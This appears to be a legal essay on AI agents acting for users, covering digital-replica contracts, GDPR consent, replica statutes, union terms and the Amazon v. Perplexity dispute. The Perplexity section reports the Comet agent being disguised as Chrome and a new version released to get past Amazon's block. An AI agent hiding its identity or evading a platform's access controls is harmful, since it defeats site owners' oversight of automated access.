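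People who use someone else's intellectual property also have no general protection for the period before they are notified that the rights have been transferred. A debtor who pays the original creditor before being notified that the debt was transferred has still cleared it. But a company that copies a photograph without the copyright owner's permission can be liable in the United States even if it honestly believed it had permission. Copyright owners can record transfers with the Copyright Office, and a record for a registered work counts as notice to everyone. The United States has no comparable register for a living person's face and voice, so an AI agent could not have checked one for Lame's.

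The debt rule is too lenient for an agent because it lets a debtor ignore what it has learned informally. Even if the shoe brand has read about the assignment in Fortune, it can keep paying Lame until it receives proper notification. An agent that has found the exclusivity clause in Lame's mailbox has no good reason to wait for a formal letter. It should at least show him the clause before accepting Holafly's offer, as a human agent would have to. An agent needs much less evidence to tell its user about a possible conflict than to refuse his instruction.

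If Rich Sparkle ignores the shoe brand's request for proof, the brand may safely pay Lame. Anhui Xiaoheiyang has no comparable duty to answer Lame's software, and would not lose an exclusive right by ignoring it. The agent would then have only what it could learn from Lame and his files. That may be enough for an endorsement that he can cancel later, with damages if he was wrong, just as a debtor who pays the wrong creditor can usually correct the mistake with money. It is a poor basis for sending his face scans to a second company to build another replica, because nobody can reliably recall a face model once others have copied it.

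So it is worth borrowing the debt rule's requirement that claimants say what they hold and prove it when asked. The rule also protects a debtor who has not been notified, but that protection should apply only to debtors.

### Could he take it back?

If the agreements did take effect and Lame regretted them, what he could undo on his own would depend on the legal form of each thing he had given.

If Lame had merely appointed Anhui Xiaoheiyang to sign his endorsement deals, he could end the appointment at any time. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority even after promising not to, though he may owe damages for breaking that promise. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Removing a stock ticker from an Instagram profile would probably not be enough, because it isn't a message to the agent and doesn't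 clearly refer to the agent's authority.

Section 3.12 describes a different kind of power, called a power given as security. It looks like an agent's authority, but it exists to benefit its holder or a third person, by protecting a title or making sure that someone performs a duty. For example, a lender might take the power to sell the borrower's ship if the loan goes unpaid. That power would do little to protect the lender if the borrower could cancel it after defaulting.

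The older law was stricter. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), the Supreme Court considered a lender who held such a power over a borrower's interest in ships. The borrower died still owing money, and Chief Justice John Marshall held that the power died with him because it gave the lender no interest in the ships themselves. Section 3.12 now includes a power that secures a duty, such as repaying a loan, even if the holder has no such interest in the property.

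Under section 3.13, the person who gave such a power cannot revoke it. It lasts until the debt or other interest it protects ends, using it becomes illegal or impossible, or the person it benefits gives it up.

Anhui Xiaoheiyang's expected earnings would not have made its power irrevocable, because courts do not count an agent's wish to keep earning commission as an interest the power protects. Rich Sparkle would have had a better argument if it had issued the shares and received a licence in return. A clause letting it sign documents in Lame's name, to register or defend the licensed rights, could then have protected something it had bought. If the shares never arrived and the licence never took effect, such a clause had little to protect. An AI agent that finds the words "irrevocable power of attorney" in a contract still has to check what interest the power protects, because the label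 is not decisive.

However, revoking an agent's power to sign would not end a licence. Lame could dismiss Anhui Xiaoheiyang as his agent and still have no right to let Holafly use his replica if he had licensed that use exclusively to someone else. To recover that right, he would need a ground for ending the licence itself, such as the buyer's failure to pay, fraud, a termination clause or a statute that makes the grant void.

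### Consent to a model of his face

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, might have given Lame another way out. Article 7 lets a person withdraw consent to the use of his personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so a livestream broadcast in May would not become illegal because Lame withdrew consent in June. But a company that relied only on his consent would have to stop using his data, and under Article 17 he could generally ask the company to erase it.

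That right to erasure could extend to the replica itself. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to mimic it. The Board considered that such a model necessarily contains personal data. Deleting only the original recordings would therefore leave personal data in the model.

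Whether Lame could use Article 7 depends on the company's legal ground for holding his data. Consent is one of several grounds in the GDPR. A company may also process ordinary personal data when it needs them to perform a contract with the person concerned. If Anhui Xiaoheiyang could rely on that ground, Lame would have no consent to withdraw. However, Article 9 generally forbids the use of biometric data to identify someone uniquely. Its exceptions include explicit consent but not the performance of a contract.

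It is unclear whether Article 9 covers a digital replica. It clearly covers unlocking a phone with a face scan, because the scan is used to check who is holding the phone. The replica is meant to imitate Lame, whose identity is already known. The terms "Face ID" and "Voice ID" in the press release suggest identification, but Rich Sparkle may have meant only scans and recordings. On a narrow reading, Article 9 covers only the steps that match a face or voice to a person, and the rest of the project could rely on the contract. A regulator might read it more broadly because the scans reveal so much and someone could easily reuse them to get past an identity check.

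The GDPR may not have applied to the companies. It covers businesses established in the EU, and businesses elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Rich Sparkle is in Hong Kong and Anhui Xiaoheiyang is in China, and they planned to enter the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia first. Lame's Italian nationality would not be enough to make the GDPR apply, because it does not depend on citizenship. His case would be stronger if a European company had made the scans or decided how to use them.

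Even if the GDPR applied, withdrawing consent would end the permission to use the data but leave the parties to argue about money. Rich Sparkle might say that it had paid for three years of a replica and received six months. But consent must be freely given, and under recital 42 of the GDPR's preamble it is not if a person cannot withdraw it without detriment. A large contractual penalty for withdrawing could therefore undermine the consent itself. Neither Article 7 nor Article 9 defines how much compensation a buyer may claim before it counts as a detriment. On the similar question of image rights, Italian courts treat permission to use a person's picture as revocable even when it is part of a paid contract, though the person who revokes it may owe compensation.

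The company running the replica might well use an AI agent too, to choose products and schedule broadcasts. Suppose Lame wrote to that agent and told it to stop broadcasting his likeness. He would not be its principal, so he could not have it promote Holafly instead. But his message could remove the company's legal ground for the next broadcast. The agent should pass the message to someone at the company who can decide, and hold the broadcast until they have.

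## Performers' replicas and the laws that limit what can be signed away

European privacy law may let a person withdraw a consent that was valid when she gave it. Some American statutes make certain grants of a voice or likeness unenforceable from the start, even if the performer signed them. An AI agent that finds such a grant in its user's files could defer to a company that has no right to decide how the voice or likeness is used. Lawmakers wrote most of these American statutes after the 2023 actors' strike, in which the studios' plans to scan performers were one of the main disputes.

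### California's three conditions

California passed AB 2602 in 2024. It is now section 927 of the state's Labor Code, and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* reproduces the text. The section applies to agreements "for the performance of personal or professional services", such as acting in a film or narrating an audiobook. A licence of someone's likeness with no work attached may fall outside it, which would matter for a deal like Lame's. A replica clause in a services contract is unenforceable only if it meets three conditions at once.

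One condition is that the clause allows a replica to do "work the individual would otherwise have performed in person". A studio that scans an actor and has the replica play his remaining scenes is replacing his work. The case is less clear when a bank wants a replica to greet each of its million customers by name, because the bank could argue that no actor would have done that job in person.

To be unenforceable, the clause must also lack "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". The section does not define those words, but "to narrate the audio edition of the sequel" would probably be specific enough and "promotional purposes" probably would not. A missing description does not make the clause unenforceable if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says the same of a broad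 description. An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it required the clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses". The film studios' trade association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it, and the committee proposed to adopt many of the changes the association wanted.

The last condition is that the performer had no qualifying representative. A lawyer qualifies only if the lawyer negotiated the replica licence for the performer and the performer signed or initialled a document that states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. A union qualifies if it represents people who do that kind of work and its collective agreement expressly covers replicas. A talent manager who is not a lawyer does not qualify, and neither would an AI agent that negotiated the fee.

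A clause is unenforceable only if all three conditions are present, so even a very vague clause is enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it. The section lets people sign away nearly everything as long as someone qualified negotiated for them.

Section 927 applies to new performances recorded on or after 1 January 2025, regardless of when the contract was signed. A clause that an actor signed in 1998 can therefore be unenforceable when a studio uses it to make a replica today.

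Subdivision (b) may still prevent a user from licensing a replica to someone else, because it preserves "any exclusivity grants contained in, or related to" the replica clause. Suppose an actor gave a games company the exclusive right to his replica, in terms too vague to enforce. Read literally, the section stops the company from making the replica but leaves his promise of exclusivity in force, so he may be unable to license a replica to a rival. A court might be reluctant to enforce exclusivity for something the company cannot use, but an AI agent should not rely on that.

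### New York's wording

New York enacted a law in December 2024 with the same three conditions as California's. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas*, differs from California's in ways that could decide a case, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, calls the two laws "substantially identical."

A clause that does not meet New York's requirements is "void and unenforceable" and contrary to public policy, which may make it harder for a company to argue that the performer later accepted it by her conduct. The New York law does not mention exclusivity grants, but it does not affect the contract's other provisions. It also defines a replica more narrowly than California's law does, as a simulation that a layperson could not readily distinguish from the real person. California's definition requires a highly realistic imitation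 that people can readily identify as the person. A voice that is plainly synthetic but unmistakably the performer's might therefore count as a replica in California but not in New York.

New York's condition about lawyers is badly drafted. It applies where the performer was not "represented by legal counsel" and the terms "are not stated clearly and conspicuously", which could mean that clear terms keep the clause enforceable even if she had no lawyer. California's version rules out that reading. New York's legislature probably intended the same, but the wording is ambiguous.

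Illinois has a comparable law, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary.

### A federal right that nobody could assign while alive

The NO FAKES bill in Congress would go further than the state laws by giving every individual a federal right to authorize digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The 2026 version is the fourth in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on 18 June, as McDermott reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters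 will have to reintroduce it.

The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would bar a living person from assigning the right. The ban would also cover involuntary transfers, so a bankruptcy court could not transfer a singer's right to her creditors. She could still license it, even exclusively, but only in writing, with a reasonably specific description of the uses, and for no more than ten years. A longer licence would be valid "only to the extent" that it kept within ten years, so a company that bought perpetual rights would probably get ten years. For a minor, the limit would be five years, the licence would end at eighteen, and a court would have to approve it.

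After a licence expires, some work made under it, such as a film that contains a licensed replica, could stay in circulation on the licence's terms.

The bill as introduced in May let an "authorized representative" sign for a living adult. The committee removed those words, so the singer, not her manager, would have to sign. It is less clear whether her AI agent could sign for her. Since the law treats software as its user's instrument, one could argue that a signature the program applies on her instruction is hers. But the rule would do little to protect her if a program could satisfy it without showing her the licence.

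Anyone who publishes a replica without permission from "the applicable right holder" could owe at least $5,000 per work, or $25,000 if the publisher is a company. Outside the special rules for online platforms, publishers are liable only if they knew the use was unauthorized or wilfully avoided knowing. A user whose AI agent has shown her the conflicting contract would struggle to claim she didn't know.

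Under the bill, the singer and a company with an exclusive licence from her are both right holders. The bill has no express rule for disagreements between them, though it makes her right "subject to the licensing of the right", which favours the company. It would also let a record company that has an exclusive recording contract with a singer sue over a replica of her, even if she never licensed her replica to it. In the car advert example, the record company could therefore have a claim without holding the right to license her voice.

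The bill would cover only licences signed after it became law, so it would not free anyone from an older contract. It would also preserve claims over replicas under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025.

### The union as a further party

SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen and recording performers, has also negotiated limits with the studios. Its members approved a new film and television contract in 2026 with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030 and amends the terms agreed after the 2023 strike, so a performer's current rights come from both.

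Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a producer that made a replica of an actor for one film needs her separate consent to use it in another film or any other medium. Her consent must be in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the use, and she generally can't give it when she is hired, except for a set of identified projects such as a trilogy. The producer must also bargain with her over pay, starting from at least a performer's daily rate. SAG-AFTRA tells its members that the producer has to ask again if the planned use changes.

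Unlike section 927, the rule on timing lets performers decide about reuse when it is easier to refuse. An actor who wants a job is in a poor position to reject a clause in its contract. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, acknowledges that a producer may decline to hire someone who will not agree to a replica. By the time a studio wants to reuse the replica elsewhere, the actor already has the first job and would lose only the new fee by refusing.

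The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the 2026 changes. Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage, and these replicas get the same contractual protection as those made from a scan. When a studio uses a replica it did not make, such as one the performer already had, it must now pay at least the daily rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would have earned them. The 2023 terms left that fee to negotiation. From July 2027, new productions will need consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.

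A producer may alter a recorded performance without fresh consent if it stays substantially as "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene, so a producer can no longer rewrite the scene afterwards and claim that the new version was scripted.

In several situations the performer's consent is not enough, or the union decides in her place. During a strike, producers may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work, even if she consented earlier. A producer that sells a replica to another company stays responsible for the contract's protections unless the buyer accepts them in writing and the union approves the buyer's finances. If a performer has died and nobody can find her authorized representative, the producer must obtain the union's consent.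 If a studio wants to use a wholly synthetic character in a human role, there is no performer to ask, so the studio must notify the union and bargain with it.

A studio that breaks these rules faces arbitration, but the 2023 text limits the remedy for misusing a replica to money, so the film may still be released even if the actor wins.

SAG-AFTRA members ratified a separate video game contract, the Interactive Media Agreement, in July 2025 after a strike of nearly a year. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) calls its AI rules a "comprehensive framework". According to the union, companies must get informed consent for replicas and pay negotiated minimums, with a higher minimum when a replica voices a chatbot inside a game. Performers may suspend their consent during a strike, so an AI agent that generates dialogue for a game company would need to check whether the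 consent on file is still active.

### Whether a person should be able to sell the right outright

The NO FAKES bill forbids assignment but allows exclusive licences. This is one side of an old argument about the right of publicity, the state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity.

The right of publicity got its name from *Haelan v. Topps* (1953), a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had signed baseball players to contracts giving it exclusive use of their pictures with its gum. Topps knew about the contracts but persuaded some of the same players to sign with it. Topps argued that the players had only a right of privacy, which was personal and could not pass to a company, so Haelan had bought only a promise not to sue. The Second Circuit disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank held that a person also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph,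 and that whoever receives an exclusive grant of that right can enforce it against others. He reasoned that a famous player's picture would usually earn him little unless he could promise an advertiser that its competitors couldn't use it.

Supporters of free transfer extend this reasoning to outright sale. A buyer who owns a voice permanently can invest in it for decades, and should be willing to pay more than one whose rights expire. A singer with a short career may prefer a large sum now. She can already sell her house and her copyrights, so it seems condescending to tell her she may not sell her voice.

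Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued against making the right of publicity transferable in *The Inalienable Right of Publicity* (2012). She distinguishes the identity-holder, the person whose identity is used, from the publicity-holder, who owns the right. When these are different people, the owner can attach the identity-holder's face to products or opinions she detests and stop her from promoting her own work. Unlike an author, who can write another novel after selling one, a singer who sells her identity still has to live with it. Rothman also points out that courts call the right freely transferable but refuse to allow some transfers. In 2006, for example, a California judge refused to transfer O. J. Simpson's right of publicity to Ron Goldman's family to help pay the damages he owed them.

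*Haelan* supports outright sale less than it first appears to. The players had granted exclusive use of their pictures with gum for a limited time, and that was enough to give the pictures their value. An outright sale mainly brings a higher price. Replicas probably raise that price, because a buyer can keep making new performances after the seller has retired, but they also greatly increase the loss of control that worries Rothman. On balance, she has the better argument about permanent transfers.

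Her concern still applies when the law allows only licences. An athlete who signs a ten-year exclusive licence at twenty may have no control over his replica for most of his career. How much control he keeps depends on how narrowly the licence describes the uses.

### "All uses in any media now known or later devised"

Suppose a narrator with no lawyer or union recorded a detective novel for a California publisher in March 2025. Her contract lets the publisher make a replica of her voice for "all uses in any media now known or later devised". Entertainment lawyers have used versions of this phrase for decades, so that a company that bought film rights would not have to negotiate again when someone invented a new format such as the DVD.

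The clause easily meets the condition about replaced work, because "all uses" includes narrating books that she would otherwise have read herself. It also lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, since it names no particular use and the words about media describe only where the replica may appear. Nobody represented her, so the remaining condition is met too. The outcome therefore depends on the exception for uses that fit the contract and the recording.

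The exception probably applies if the publisher uses the replica to correct three misread lines in the same novel, because the narrator agreed to record that book and the corrected lines sound like the rest of it. The sequel is a harder case because the reading style would be similar, but she agreed to narrate one book, and the replica would deprive her of a second fee. A bank advert in her voice almost certainly falls outside the exception.

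The publisher could argue that the exception requires uses "consistent with the terms of the contract", and that every use is consistent because one of those terms allows all uses. A court should reject this argument because it would exempt the vaguest clauses from a rule about vagueness. Even if the court accepted it, the publisher would still have to show that the advert matched the fundamental character of a recorded detective novel.

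If a lawyer had negotiated the same clause for her and she had initialled clear commercial terms, section 927 would not stop even the advert. The NO FAKES bill would treat that case differently, because its licence rules require a description even when a lawyer has helped.

### An agent that finds the clause

Suppose the narrator now asks her AI agent to license a replica of her voice to a language-learning app, and the agent finds the publisher's contract. If the clause is unenforceable, it gives the publisher no right to decide about the app, and even a valid clause might not. Permission for "all uses" is broad but not exclusive, so she can license the same voice to someone else unless she promised exclusivity in the contract. If she did, that promise may still bind her under California's subdivision (b), even though the replica clause is unenforceable.

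The agent cannot settle all of this from the contract alone. A contract rarely states whether a lawyer negotiated it or only read it, and it may specify another state's law. The agent should ask the narrator about the lawyer, since she can answer in a few seconds. A court would have to decide whether a description is "reasonably specific", and a confident answer from the agent could mislead her in either direction.

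The agent can still negotiate the fee and prepare the licence for the app company. If the contract contains an exclusivity promise that might still bind her, the agent should hold off on signing and suggest that she show that page to a lawyer. It should also check what the licence would have her guarantee. Licences often require the person granting them to warrant that no earlier deal conflicts with the new one, and she should not give that warranty until she knows whether the exclusivity promise still binds her.

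An AI agent working for the publisher should be more cautious with the same clause. If an employee tells it to generate the bank advert, the clause is the only evidence that the narrator agreed, and it is probably unenforceable for that use. The agent should ask the employee to get the narrator's signed consent to the advert, which would take an email and a fee.

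## An account held under a platform's terms: Amazon v. Perplexity

A narrator who holds every right in her own voice still needs other companies' websites to sell it. Her AI agent logs in to her accounts on those sites, which are governed by platform terms, the contract a company sets for everyone who uses its service. Unlike Gutman or Lame, she gives up nothing she already owned by accepting the terms. They limit her access from the first day, and the company may also want some control over which software uses the account.

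The first major American case on whether the user's permission is enough began in November 2025, when Amazon sued the startup Perplexity AI. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon.com for its user. The shoppers had given their permission, but Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity to keep its agent off the site.

### How Comet shops

Comet is a browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a pack of printer paper, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, which the browser carries out.

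Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive pictures of pages that Amazon has already sent to the user. Perplexity also says that users' login details stay on their own machines, according to Sriram and Nair's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have indicated to Amazon when the Assistant was active, and Smith sees that choice as the core of the dispute. With such a string, Amazon could have admitted the shopper and blocked the Assistant. Amazon says that Comet instead identified itself as Chrome.

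### From the first warning to the injunction

According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024, when a Perplexity tool called "Buy with Pro" placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon detected Comet in its store in August 2025. It told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that AI agents had to operate openly in its store, and he allegedly replied that Comet was not "agentic". Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

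In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of doing this knowingly, and it sued a few days later. The complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), describes Perplexity as an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that users had the right to choose their own assistants and that Amazon, which was developing its own shopping agents, wanted to protect its advertising business.

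Amazon relied on two laws against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

Federal trial judge Maxine Chesney called the case close at a hearing in March 2026 but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping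 Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who enters Amazon's computers?

On 4 August 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction. Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed a computer and that it lacked authorization. The judges thought Amazon unlikely to prove access, so they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file or folder. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains such access, a word that covers people and companies. Smith reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot itself be the intruder. His reading matches DeMott's view that a program is an instrument of whoever uses it.

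He still had to decide whether Comet was the user's tool or Perplexity's. Someone who uses a tool to get in has still entered, as a burglar does when he opens a window with a crowbar. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without Apple entering the shop's computers. Amazon answered that Safari does not decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which Perplexity says "behaves like an efficient human shopper".

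The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not gain access merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. On this view, Perplexity resembles a friend on the telephone telling a shopper which aisle to try. The comparison is somewhat generous to Perplexity, because the Assistant also carries out actions for the user.

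Smith also based his reading on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters even in a private lawsuit, because the CFAA's words have the same meaning there as in a prosecution. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, shoppers who asked it to go there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime, and Smith thought it unlikely that Congress wanted that.

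Smith's treatment of the California law is less convincing. The law defines access to include causing input to a computer, and it also forbids causing someone else's computer to be accessed without permission. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the clicks that reach Amazon. Smith replied that liability under the law still depends on who is responsible, and he said that was the user. He did not explain why the user and Perplexity could not both be responsible.

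### Why two Facebook cases did not settle it

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit ruling. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered rewards to users who invited others, and it used Facebook to message those users' friends. Power continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA because the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own.

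Those facts are close to Amazon's. However, the judges in *Power Ventures* discussed only authorization and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Smith conceded that their description implied it had, but he did not treat that unexamined assumption as a test for who accesses a computer.

Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a Californian trial court considered a browser extension called UpVoice. It recorded what Facebook sent to users during their normal browsing and passed it to BrandTotal. The court did not treat this as access to Facebook's computers, because the extension only collected data that had already reached the user. The Assistant does more, since it moves around the site and causes the browser to request new pages.

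Under *Power Ventures*, which is still law, a user's permission does not protect a company from CFAA liability if the company enters a platform's computers after the platform has told it to stop. The August ruling therefore does not mean that a shopper's consent overrides Amazon's refusal.

### What the judges left open

Smith wrote that the judges did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to access Amazon's computers through it. Law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers that the technical design matters for this reason. If an AI agent uses a browser on the developer's own servers, those servers contact the website, and the developer has a weaker argument that only the user accessed it. "Buy with Pro" might also have been harder to defend than Comet, because Perplexity managed the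 accounts. A shopper might notice no difference between the two, because both buy what she asks for.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity may face other claims. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman compares the dispute to *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that helped brokers buy scarce tickets. He understands that the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG, but Ticketmaster still won against RMG. Goldman expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs if courts now examine how much help each AI company gives its users.

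The judges also left open tort claims such as trespass to chattels, which protects movable property, including computers, from interference. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe two cases that suggest its limits. In 2000 eBay won an injunction against a company whose crawler generated about 1.5% of its daily traffic. In 2003 Intel lost against a man who had sent mass emails to its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. Amazon would probably need evidence that Comet burdens its computers, which a few shoppers buying paper would not provide.

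Contract law may be more useful to Amazon than hacking law. In footnote 5, Smith wrote that the ruling does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". In an earlier case, hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded the Ninth Circuit that this was probably not hacking. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray note.

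Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depended on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could change the result.

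The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon relied there on the shopper's contract, as footnote 5 allows, and did not mention hacking.

### Consent, authorization and breach

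The popup makes it easy to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the user consented to what the agent did, whether the platform authorized the agent, and whether the user broke her contract with the platform.

| Example | Did the user consent? | Did the platform authorize the agent? | Did the user break her contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet buys paper that a shopper asked for on Amazon | Yes | No | Possibly, under Amazon's Conditions of Use |
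| Amazon's own assistant orders something she did not ask for | No | Yes | No |
| Comet uses a shop that has written to Perplexity to object, but whose customer terms do not mention agents | Yes | No | Probably not |

In the last example, the shop's letter may affect Perplexity's legal position, but it does not add a clause to the customer's contract, and she may never have heard of the letter.

It is less clear whether the Amazon shopper breaks her contract. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, but she doesn't control the user-agent string Perplexity chooses. Amazon could argue that she is responsible for the software she uses, as the law of agency suggests. She could reply that the rule is meant for the company that built the software. Amazon can avoid that argument by telling customers that a particular agent is unauthorized, as it did with Muse.

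Even a clear breach of platform terms is not necessarily hacking. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* quotes the Supreme Court's warning in *Van Buren* that treating every such breach as a crime would cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Users probably have more reason to fear losing their accounts than being sued. The head of product at the social network X has threatened to ban users who experiment with some kinds of automated access.

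A platform's authorization also does not settle anyone else's rights. If a website for licensing voices allows AI agents, the singer's agent may log in and offer her voice, but the record company can still forbid the advert. Other people's rights do not settle the platform's authorization either. Gutman owned her Instagram account in the court's provisional view, and JLM could have approved a post, but neither fact would have obliged Instagram to let an AI agent publish it.

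### A right to send an agent

Pattison and colleagues think platforms have too much power to refuse AI agents. Writing in July 2026, before the Ninth Circuit ruled, they argue for a strong presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an AI agent. They reason that a delegate claims no new right. When a relative makes medical decisions for an incapacitated patient, she exercises the patient's authority, so blocking her blocks the patient. They also compare an AI agent to a browser, which a website should not choose for its visitors.

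Platforms often forbid users to share an account with a friend, but Pattison and colleagues argue that this doesn't justify forbidding agents too. The friend may get something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent would never have been a customer, so the platform loses no sale when a user sends one.

The comparison with patients is weak because a shopper's access to her account comes partly from her contract with Amazon, whereas a patient's authority over her body does not come from the hospital. If the contract bars access through an outside agent, she has no wider permission to delegate. The argument works better as a reason to limit what platforms may put in their terms, much as California limits replica clauses. Pattison and colleagues want the law to set such limits. They acknowledge that American competition law imposes no general duty to help a rival, and look mainly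 to legislation. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which addresses a closely related subject.

Their presumption comes with conditions. Agents would have to identify themselves and show that a user had authorized them, though they would not necessarily have to name her if she could have visited anonymously. An agent would have to stay within its user's instructions, so it could not also collect training data for its developer. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict agents only to address concrete risks, using the least restrictive means that would work.

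Comet would have failed the first condition. But Perplexity had a practical reason not to label the Assistant, since Amazon had already refused to admit it and a label would have made it easy to block. A law that requires agents to identify themselves also needs to limit platforms' power to block them, or it would mainly help the platforms.

Amazon's main reply concerns security. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), it argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents. An agent that misreads a page could empty a shopper's bank account, and Amazon might have to handle the refunds. But its evidence against Comet was limited. Smith noted that only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.com.

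Amazon has since said that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, although Meta said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". If Amazon is right, it has a stronger security case against Muse than it had against Comet. Pattison and colleagues would let a platform act on credible safety tests before anyone is harmed, but they would still ask whether a smaller step, such as making the shopper confirm each payment, would be enough.

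Platforms also complain about the cost of handling traffic from agents. Some have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. But by one estimate, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. The proposed presumption would not protect those crawlers, and it would let platforms restrict agents that overload a site. The cost Amazon documented best in court was the many hours its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Amazon incurred that cost because it decided to block Comet, so the cost cannot justify the decision.

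The hardest disagreement is about control. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app sells meals to its own customers, while Muse uses an account that the shopper already has with Amazon. Amazon also told reporters that agents bypass its personalized pages and show people products chosen without regard to their shopping history. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law has long allowed screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how a visitor sees a page.

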